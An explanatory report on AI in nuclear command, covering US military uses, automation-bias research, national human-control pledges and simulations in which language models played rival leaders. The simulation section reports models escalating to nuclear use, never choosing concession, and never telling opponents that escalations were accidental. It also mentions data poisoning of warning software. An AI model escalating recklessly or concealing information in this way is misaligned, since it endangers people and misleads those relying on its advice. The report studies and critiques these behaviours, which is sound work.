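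The theory is that automation makes a threat more believable, which then makes people more willing to give in. Only the first experiment clearly supports both steps. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation is the steering-wheel argument that the experiments set out to test.

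The effect on the MPs was also modest. Nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten MPs, and the average shift on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18 points, according to an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). That version also included a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first experiment, 35 percent of the public thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague threat, compared with 56 percent after an explicit one. Making the threat explicit therefore had a large effect, whether or not a computer was involved.

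Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the MPs' results are mixed and that the incentive to automate may be "somewhat limited." *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their summary for general readers, is less cautious. One sentence reports that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, without separating the MPs from the public.

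They also stress that their results are no reason to build such a system, and that leaders may not want to give up control. They chose Russia for the scenario partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin had switched it on and whether he had kept a secret way to switch it off.

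## AI in American nuclear command

The United States has no announced plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. In February 2026 a senior defense official said the Pentagon was not considering any policy that would let AI make this decision, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story. But the military is using, developing or discussing AI for most other nuclear tasks, from detecting missiles to maintaining silos. The president keeps sole authority to order a launch, though some of these uses could change what he decides.

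### From missile warning to maintenance

The label "AI" covers several kinds of software. Early-warning systems have long used rule-based programs to recognize a missile launch and calculate its path, with people checking the result (Mishra and Reiner, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). Engineers write the rules, so the same data always produce the same answer and people can trace how the program reached it. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples. It is better at recognizing complicated patterns, but it is harder to check how it reached an answer. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning programs that produce text.

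The table shows the publicly known uses in late 2026.

| Step | In use | In development or sought | Stated intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Rule-based detection and tracking | Machine learning to remove false missile tracks | |
| Assessment | Pathfinder, which combines data from over 300 sensors | Software to combine data on space and missile threats | |
| Planning options | | Decision support tools for leaders | New options in minutes instead of hours |
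| Briefing the president | None known | Possibly the same tools | |
| Sending orders | | | Choosing the fastest and safest route for a message |
| Maintenance | Programs that predict equipment failures | One AI interface for missile records | |

Before NORAD had Pathfinder, data from different sensors stayed in separate systems, so nobody could see it all together. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that would combine scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of threats. The effort was still at an early stage, with responses due by September 24. Existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced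 objects", according to the request, which Peck (2026) quotes in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

The plans for the later steps are vaguer. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that the military was developing decision support tools, software that gathers, ranks or summarizes information and options for the person who decides. A month later he said he wanted AI to help him come back with options in "a couple of minutes" rather than a couple of hours if the president asked for something new. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports both remarks. At a conference in 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested that AI could find the safest path for an order when an enemy had compromised some communications.

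Maintenance is the least alarming use of AI, because a program that wrongly predicts a broken part mostly wastes time and money. Maintenance data on the Air Force's Minuteman III missiles is spread across 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface for it, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The missiles may have to stay in service until they are 66 years old, or perhaps 80.

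Progress seems to be slow. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it was still adopting AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) is hard to square on this point with what Strategic Command had told Congress that March. It saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", in the wording quoted by Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*.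 ("ML" is machine learning.)

Part of the disagreement is probably about the word "directly". Shanahan was more worried about intelligence systems and conventional weapons whose data are used in nuclear decisions. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more networks feed into them. An official could therefore truthfully deny that AI is in the nuclear system while AI shapes much of the information that system receives.

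### Missile defense and the dispute with Anthropic

The military may let software shoot down missiles with less human control than it would require for retaliation. The U.S. Space Force plans to demonstrate interceptors in space by 2028 and wants to integrate AI with them and with the sensors that track missiles. Eisenhower made a similar distinction when he gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, starting with air defense, where a mistake would do less harm.

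Missile defense also came up in a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and did not allow the military to use them for autonomous weapons. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, questioned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about this rule in early December. Michael reportedly asked whether the rule would make Anthropic refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them.

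People familiar with the administration told Semafor that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed allowed missile defense. The Washington Post's account, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, includes the same denial but differs in describing an intercontinental ballistic missile and placing the meeting in January. No public record shows who is right.

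The question was about interceptors, so the exchange is not evidence that anyone wanted Claude to launch nuclear weapons. It does raise an unusual problem of control, because if the Pentagon's account is accurate, officials would have had to reach a company executive within minutes, someone with no place in the chain of command. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the contract would have settled the matter beforehand. The company also said that the military had used Claude to analyze intelligence and plan operations, the kinds of use outside nuclear command that worried Shanahan. In February 2026, at the height of the dispute, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology.

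AI could also draw the United States into a nuclear crisis before anyone has launched a missile. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, based on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, describes the growing use of AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and prevent it by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. A conventional strike would need no nuclear order or codes, but a country about to lose its missiles might fire them. The evidence for an impending launch would also be weaker than the evidence in a launch warning, since a missile truck leaving its garrison may be on an exercise.

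### Why even a good detector is usually wrong

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are rare. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 days without an attack.

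Over a million days there would be 10 attacks, and the sensor would detect 9.9 of them on average and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would therefore be real, even though it was right on 99.9 percent of days. The false alarm rate is fairly realistic. One in 1,000 days is one every 2.7 years, and Brzezinski counted seven false alarms between 1960 and 1978, or one every 2.6 years.

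Now suppose that officers act only if a second sensor, equally accurate, also reports an attack.

| Over a million days | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Two sensors with a shared flaw | 9.8 | 101 | 9% |

The American rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack is valuable because it makes false alarms much rarer. If the sensors fail independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. However, the pair will miss 2 percent of attacks instead of the 1 percent that a single sensor would miss.

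The last row assumes that one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that affects both, such as a faulty computer handling data from both. That overlap produces about 100 joint false alarms and cuts the share of alarms that are real from 91 percent to 9 percent. A third or fourth sensor with the same flaw would hardly help.

Software that combines sensor data could create such a flaw. If the officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had seen only a combined picture, a mistake in the software would have looked like agreement among the sensors. Combining data is still useful, but officers would also need each sensor's own data and time to look at it.

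Better software would reduce false alarms, but an individual alarm would still be untrustworthy. If machine learning cut the false alarms in the example by a factor of ten, about 100 would remain for every 9.9 real ones, so 91 percent of alarms would be false.

How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on the current risk of attack. If the chance of attack rose to 1 in 1,000 a day during a war, about half of the original sensor's alarms would be real. Interpreting an alarm therefore requires judging the political situation as well as the sensor data. Agahi doubts that AI systems will have the political and military context to do this. People can also misjudge the situation, and an officer who overestimates the danger of war will be too ready to believe a false alarm.

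### How decision support can move the choice

Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that most people who think about AI and nuclear weapons think first of leaders handing their judgment to a machine. AI decision support could shift part of that judgment to a machine even if the president kept all his current formal powers.

In June 1980, contradictions between warning screens gave officers a clue that the equipment was faulty. An AI program designed to give the president one clear estimate might remove such contradictions as noise, so he would not see the best reason to doubt the estimate.

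The measure used to rank the options also matters. If a program ranks possible strikes by how many enemy missiles each would destroy, large, immediate strikes will come first, because a strike cannot destroy missiles that have already left their silos. If it ranks them by fewest expected deaths, smaller strikes will rank higher, and waiting may come first if it is on the list. Someone has to choose the measure, probably months or years before the crisis, and the president may never be told that another could have been used.

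The default is whatever happens if the president does not ask for something else. In a hypothetical case, officers prepare the top-ranked strike while he is still being briefed, so that it needs only his approval, while any other choice would take two more minutes. He could still choose differently, but that would be a serious delay when he has only about seven minutes to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

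In all these examples the president still gives the order, so the weapons remain under human control. But the elected leader has less control, because engineers and officers he may never have met have already settled part of the question. This happens without AI too, since planners write the strike options and a general recommends one, but software could make those earlier choices harder to see. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, told the Post that keeping a human in the loop was not enough, and that the question was how far AI would influence that human.

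### Refusing a machine and refusing a general

A president can ask a general how he knows, whether anyone disagrees and what would change his mind, and may know from experience that this general exaggerates. A program's recommendation may come with a figure such as "97 percent" and no obvious motive. Language models also give fluent explanations, which make their advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The president would probably hear the recommendation from a general who agreed with it, so to reject it he would have to overrule both the general and the program.

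But a computer may also be easier to refuse. A president can reject its advice without humiliating anyone, and he can say that he did not trust a machine with so many lives. People sometimes distrust machines that are right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

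Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to rely on the algorithm. Their military training may explain this difference, but the experiment cannot prove it.

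*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often medical specialists gave up a correct judgment because of an AI system's advice. The specialists judged whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above 25 percent, then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7 percent of all cases. Time pressure did not make them give in more often, but it made their estimates worse when they did.

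Experts may be less prone to automation bias when the task is part of their real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used paid online participants who had little reason to check the answers. This is reassuring about officers at the warning centers, who do this work every day, but less so about presidents, who rarely practice.

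In both the West Point and the medical experiments, participants formed their own judgment before they saw any advice. A president has no independent source of warning data, so he has no initial judgment to defend. People also check automated advice less when they have a lot to think about. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so a warning program that had been right for ten years might get the least scrutiny when it failed.

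The experiments do not show that a machine's advice is generally harder to refuse than a general's. No one has tested a president, and the stakes in a survey are nothing like those in a nuclear war. But a hurried president who has no independent view and is advised by a system that is nearly always right would be particularly poorly placed to notice a mistake.

### The case for decision support

Supporters mainly argue that AI could save time. Faster processing of satellite and radar data would give leaders more time to decide, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The gain after a missile warning would be modest. If software cut the first assessment from four minutes to one, and nothing else took up the time saved, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

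Cotton's goal of preparing new options within minutes could matter more. A president who wants a smaller strike than any in the existing plans may now have to choose between a plan he dislikes and a long wait. A quick alternative might help keep a war limited. But speed can also make restraint harder. The secret planning for nuclear use at Khe Sanh took long enough for it to leak and for Johnson to stop it. If a program had produced a finished plan in an afternoon, the request might have reached him before anyone could object.

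AI could also catch errors that people miss. Agahi suggests using it to compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, and to watch for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. The 1980 alarms came from a computer that put 2s where there should have been zeros, a pattern a monitoring program might notice in seconds. But the monitoring program would also need checking, because the one that technicians installed after the first June alarm failed to catch the error three days later.

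Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, while people keep the launch decision. The models seem most useful for this before a crisis, when experts have time to question the results. Neuman argued for AI more bluntly at the 2025 conference, saying that if the military did not consider it, "then we're going to lose".

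### The case against it

Shanahan's main objection is that AI may give leaders false confidence in their picture of events. A tidy display can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Agahi uses an example from conventional war to warn about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. In February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people.

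The data are also scarce. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test their programs on missile tests, space launches and simulations. A program may do very well on these and still fail on a new missile or an attack designed to look unfamiliar. No one could measure a detection rate like the 99 percent in the example above for a real system.

An enemy could deceive the software. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns of data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a program relies on, and of new openings for cyberattacks. Shanahan adds that forged audio or video of a leader could distort an assessment during a crisis. Correll, the current commander of Strategic Command, said in 2026 that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions,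 according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

Small errors could also build up as information passes from one program to another. Suppose a report goes through five programs, each of which handles it correctly 99 percent of the time. If nobody checks it along the way, it will arrive intact only about 95 percent of the time. The last program may still present the result with high confidence, because it has no information about the earlier mistakes. Shanahan thinks the president and his advisers may not realize that AI contributed to a report. He judged the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Better models would reduce the brittleness more than the opacity.

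Having a person check the output is the usual answer to these objections, but Neuman's own remarks show how difficult that could be. He said that AI would have to choose the route for an order because a human operator could not tell which signals an enemy had compromised. He also said that a human had to be in the loop because, if the data were corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output was sound. But a person who sees only the output has no better way of finding out than the machine does. The check helps only if that person has other evidence and the knowledge and time to use it.

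As safeguards, officers could keep direct access to each sensor and record their own judgment before seeing the machine's output. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for the military to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends judging the risks of AI within a country's wider nuclear posture, which may matter more than any feature of the software. An error by a warning program is far more dangerous if the president expects to launch within minutes than if the president is prepared to wait until a warhead lands.

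## Simulated nuclear crises with human players and language models

Researchers simulate nuclear crises because they can't test on a real president how a threatened command system or a computer's advice would affect the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first simulations used human players, and more recently researchers have put language models in the leader's place.

### Human players who might lose control of their weapons

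*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) uses a war game to study what leaders might do if an enemy could hack into their nuclear command system. The 580 players took part at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, at sites in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

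The players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor had stirred up an uprising in one of the country's regions and claimed the territory. In the second, which 97 teams played, the neighbor invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario they played, but no opposing team responded to their plans.

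Some teams learned that the neighbor had a cyberweapon that could probably stop them from launching their nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. A second group had the same cyberweapon to use against the neighbor. A third group had the cyberweapon and was also vulnerable to the neighbor's, and a fourth had no cyberweapon and faced none.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only nine did in the second, and all nine had the cyberweapon. Nuclear use was most common, at 21 percent, among teams that had the cyberweapon and no weakness of their own, though nine teams are too few for the exact percentages to mean much. No team with only the weakness used nuclear weapons, although many theorists expect a country that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons to fire them early. Some players on those teams said they held back because they doubted the weapons would work.

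Schneider and colleagues write that many teams with the weakness turned to predelegation or automation because they feared losing control. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the neighbor about this policy. Another wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces." A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

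The first of these plans kept the weapons under human control but took that control away from the leader. Its conditions for using them were also dangerously broad. Like the North Korean law of 2022, it could have allowed a nuclear strike in response to a cyberattack that had killed nobody, and a commander whose phone line went dead would have had to work out whether hackers had caused it.

The teams' plans are good evidence that experienced people think of these remedies when they fear being cut off, but weaker evidence of how often leaders would adopt them, because Schneider and colleagues give examples but no count. The researchers also deliberately simulated a worst-case weakness, and they say such an attack would be unlikely to work unless a country had built a highly centralized command system with very few backups.

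In the second scenario, more than 80 percent of the teams that had the cyberweapon used it, and about 30 percent of the teams without it included one in their plans. If real governments behaved the same way, each would give the other a reason to delegate decisions on nuclear use.

The players' restraint may not carry over to a leader who decides alone. The teams decided together, and one player acting as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. An American president's cabinet could not stop a launch that way in the few minutes available.

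### Language models as rival leaders

Research on how language models behave in such crises began in earnest in 2024, when Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in war games escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, put newer models in charge of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21.

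Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced its intended move and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game.

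At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use or higher in 95 percent of the games. This figure, which headlines emphasized, is an upper limit on the share of games in which a weapon exploded, because Payne's category covers everything from a single strike upward, including two options that are only threats to attack cities. Such a threat was Claude's highest move in nine of its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts as two). King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), also gives a figure of 95 percent, but for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a much milder step.

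A long game also gives players many chances to use nuclear weapons. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose battlefield nuclear use or a more severe option in at most 11 percent of its moves. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 moves. If each move independently had a 10 percent chance of being nuclear, 96 percent of games that long would include at least one nuclear move, and with a 2 percent chance, 47 percent would.

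In roughly 650 moves, the language models never chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear moves.

All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Of the three, only Gemini's was deliberate. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents and unauthorized actions. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, even a signal, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a move one to three steps more aggressive. In one case, GPT-5.2 ordered several battlefield strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

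Accidents happened 46 times, and only the side that had the accident was informed that it was one. No model ever disclosed this to its opponent, although the prompts suggested considering it. The opponents took the accidents for deliberate escalation. Several of Kennedy's advisers made a similar mistake when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission.

### What the deadlines changed

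Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whichever side held more territory would win.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached battlefield nuclear use or higher, out of 14 appearances | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| All-out nuclear attacks | 0 | 1, by choice | 2, by accident |
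| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under a deadline. It reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its opponents had often come to predict restraint and did not predict the escalation. The result supports Payne's conclusion that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another.

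It is less clear that the deadline itself caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the prompt included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation." In another, defeat meant the destruction of the government, and the prompt included the statement that "all options must be considered." Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. Two of the three all-out attacks came on turns 4 and 5 of a scenario with a 15-turn limit, so they were not last-minute gambles.

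A game over mineral deposits is better evidence for a deadline effect, since neither side's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a battlefield nuclear weapon and won. This was a sensible move under the rules because the game ended before the other side could retaliate, but a real president would have to deal with the consequences.

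This deadline also differs from the one a president faces after a missile warning, because the models had as much time to reason on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore provide evidence about how a model behaves when it is about to lose, but not about how anyone would decide with only seven minutes to think.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI published a much larger test that used single questions instead of a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models what a country should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries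 from acquiring them. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, for about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. There was no correct answer. The main score was the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. It ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these responses recommended a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer version than the one Payne tested, made none.

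The rate depended more on which country the model was advising than on the wording of the prompt. In otherwise identical situations, the average rate across the models was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in doctrine, such as Pakistan's threat of early nuclear use. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised the idea of a long-range nuclear strike clearly increased the rate for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

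The models' answers also varied between attempts. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. On 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and not in others. A leader who saw only one answer would not know that another attempt might have produced a very different one. Repeating the question would reveal this variation, but a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

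A model's caution in a crisis also did not predict its other advice. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of responses, more often than any other model, but it advised against cooperating on arms control 69 percent of the time. Nearly every response from every model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

### How much comes from the rules and the prompts

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in most of its games in Payne's study, but it almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, where the sentences about survival raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by only about 4 points. Alarming language alone therefore probably does not explain its behavior in the games. The repeated turns, the hostile opponent and the scoring are more likely explanations.

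The scoring favored escalation. Aggressive moves gained territory, accidents only made moves more aggressive, and ending the crisis peacefully earned no reward. The game counted an all-out attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn. A side that launched alone could win outright, although in reality the other side's surviving submarines could still retaliate. The models did not see the numbers behind their options, but after each turn they could see who had gained territory.

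The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models played very differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 repeatedly lost games without a deadline because it did not escalate enough. In one such game against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns.

Some of the behavior was also role-playing. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", but its prompt had already described the leader it was playing as known for "unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing." Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it led. That is a reasonable answer about the differences between models, but it does not show how any of them would behave with a more neutral description. According to Jensen and colleagues, another researcher found that language mattered too, with some models recommending a nuclear strike far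 less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Giving models a list of options also limits the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation responses, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

### No real stakes and no comparison with people

Schneider's war game, like the virtual-reality experiments on presidential decisions, had no real stakes for its players. A language model would have nothing at stake even when advising a president in a real crisis. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, reports "little sense of horror or revulsion" in what the models wrote about all-out nuclear war. He suggests that the human taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which the models lack. He may be right, but models might also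 be less careful in an obvious game than with a real request.

A New York Post headline in February 2026 described the models as "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts." Payne had no human players, so his study cannot support that comparison. His 95 percent is also not comparable with the 9 percent of Schneider's teams that used nuclear weapons, because her teams wrote a single plan for each scenario, with no opponent and no score. A fair comparison would need people and models to play the same game. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

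The tests of language models also leave out much of what makes nuclear command difficult. The model in Payne's games played a leader with no generals asking for weapons, no advisers and no risk of being cut off from the forces. Only Schneider's game tested whether a leader would delegate. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced those in both studies, so the particular scores may already be out of date.

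### If no government lets a model decide

The most basic objection is that no government plans to put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgment to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to do so. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for nuclear decisions. It also argues that militaries have little need for AI in these decisions because they choose most nuclear targets in advance.

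The objection is a good reason not to read Payne's games as a forecast. But the choices Schneider's teams made suggest leaders might be less attached to control than AI Frontiers assumes. Her players were not heads of state, but many were senior professionals, and some turned to automatic retaliation once they thought an enemy could cut them off.

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne acknowledged in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he argues that models already advise military strategists and will probably do so more as they improve. AI Frontiers doubts that a leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against his own judgment. But advice can also influence a leader before he has formed a judgment, especially given automation bias.

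A model might influence a decision by leaving out options. If a planning tool avoided concessions as consistently as Payne's models did, it might never suggest a limited withdrawal, and a hurried president might not think to ask for one. The benchmark is some reason for optimism, since the models tested in it often recommended no escalation. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to study next whether a model's tendencies change what its users decide.

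## National pledges to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Most of the pledges are a single sentence long, and small differences in wording change what they rule out. They do much more to rule out a machine that launches by itself than to keep the decision with an elected leader.

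| Date | Who | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain, in its defense AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France, in a joint paper | Human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States, in its nuclear posture review | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President" |
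| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| November 2025 | China, in a white paper on arms control | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", and weapons stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
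| February 2026 | India's foreign secretary | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States, in a report to a treaty conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| May 2026 | Russia, in a report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |

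Pakistan's position is less direct. In a submission to the United Nations, it supported "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse the principle. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so Pakistan may have been asking others for a promise without making one itself. But in 2024 it endorsed the final document of a South Korean summit on military AI, and that document used almost the same words as the American, British and French paper.

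### What "decision", "informing" and "executing" cover

Suppose software reports an incoming attack, a second program drafts a recommended strike, the president approves it, a communications system carries the order, and crews fire the missiles. A promise of human control over the "decision", such as India's or the one by Biden and Xi, covers only the president's approval. A promise that includes "informing" the decision also covers the warning and the recommendation, and one that includes "executing" it also covers the order and the launch.

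Section 1638 requires human action in carrying out the president's decisions. A president who relied entirely on a machine's assessment of an attack would not violate that requirement, as long as people executed the order.

Under the American proposal for a "dead hand", the president would already have chosen the responses that the system would carry out in automatic mode. Supporters could therefore argue that a human had made the decision, only earlier than usual. Section 1638 might not rule out the system either if crews still turned the keys. The word "informing" is the main obstacle to the proposal, because software would normally judge whether the attack was real.

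Yet "informing" is also the hardest of the three words to define. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have not specified which actions must stay in human hands. Computers have processed warning data for decades, so the word cannot mean that people do everything. A government could decide that combining sensor data is not a "critical" action, or that an officer who forwards the result provides enough human involvement.

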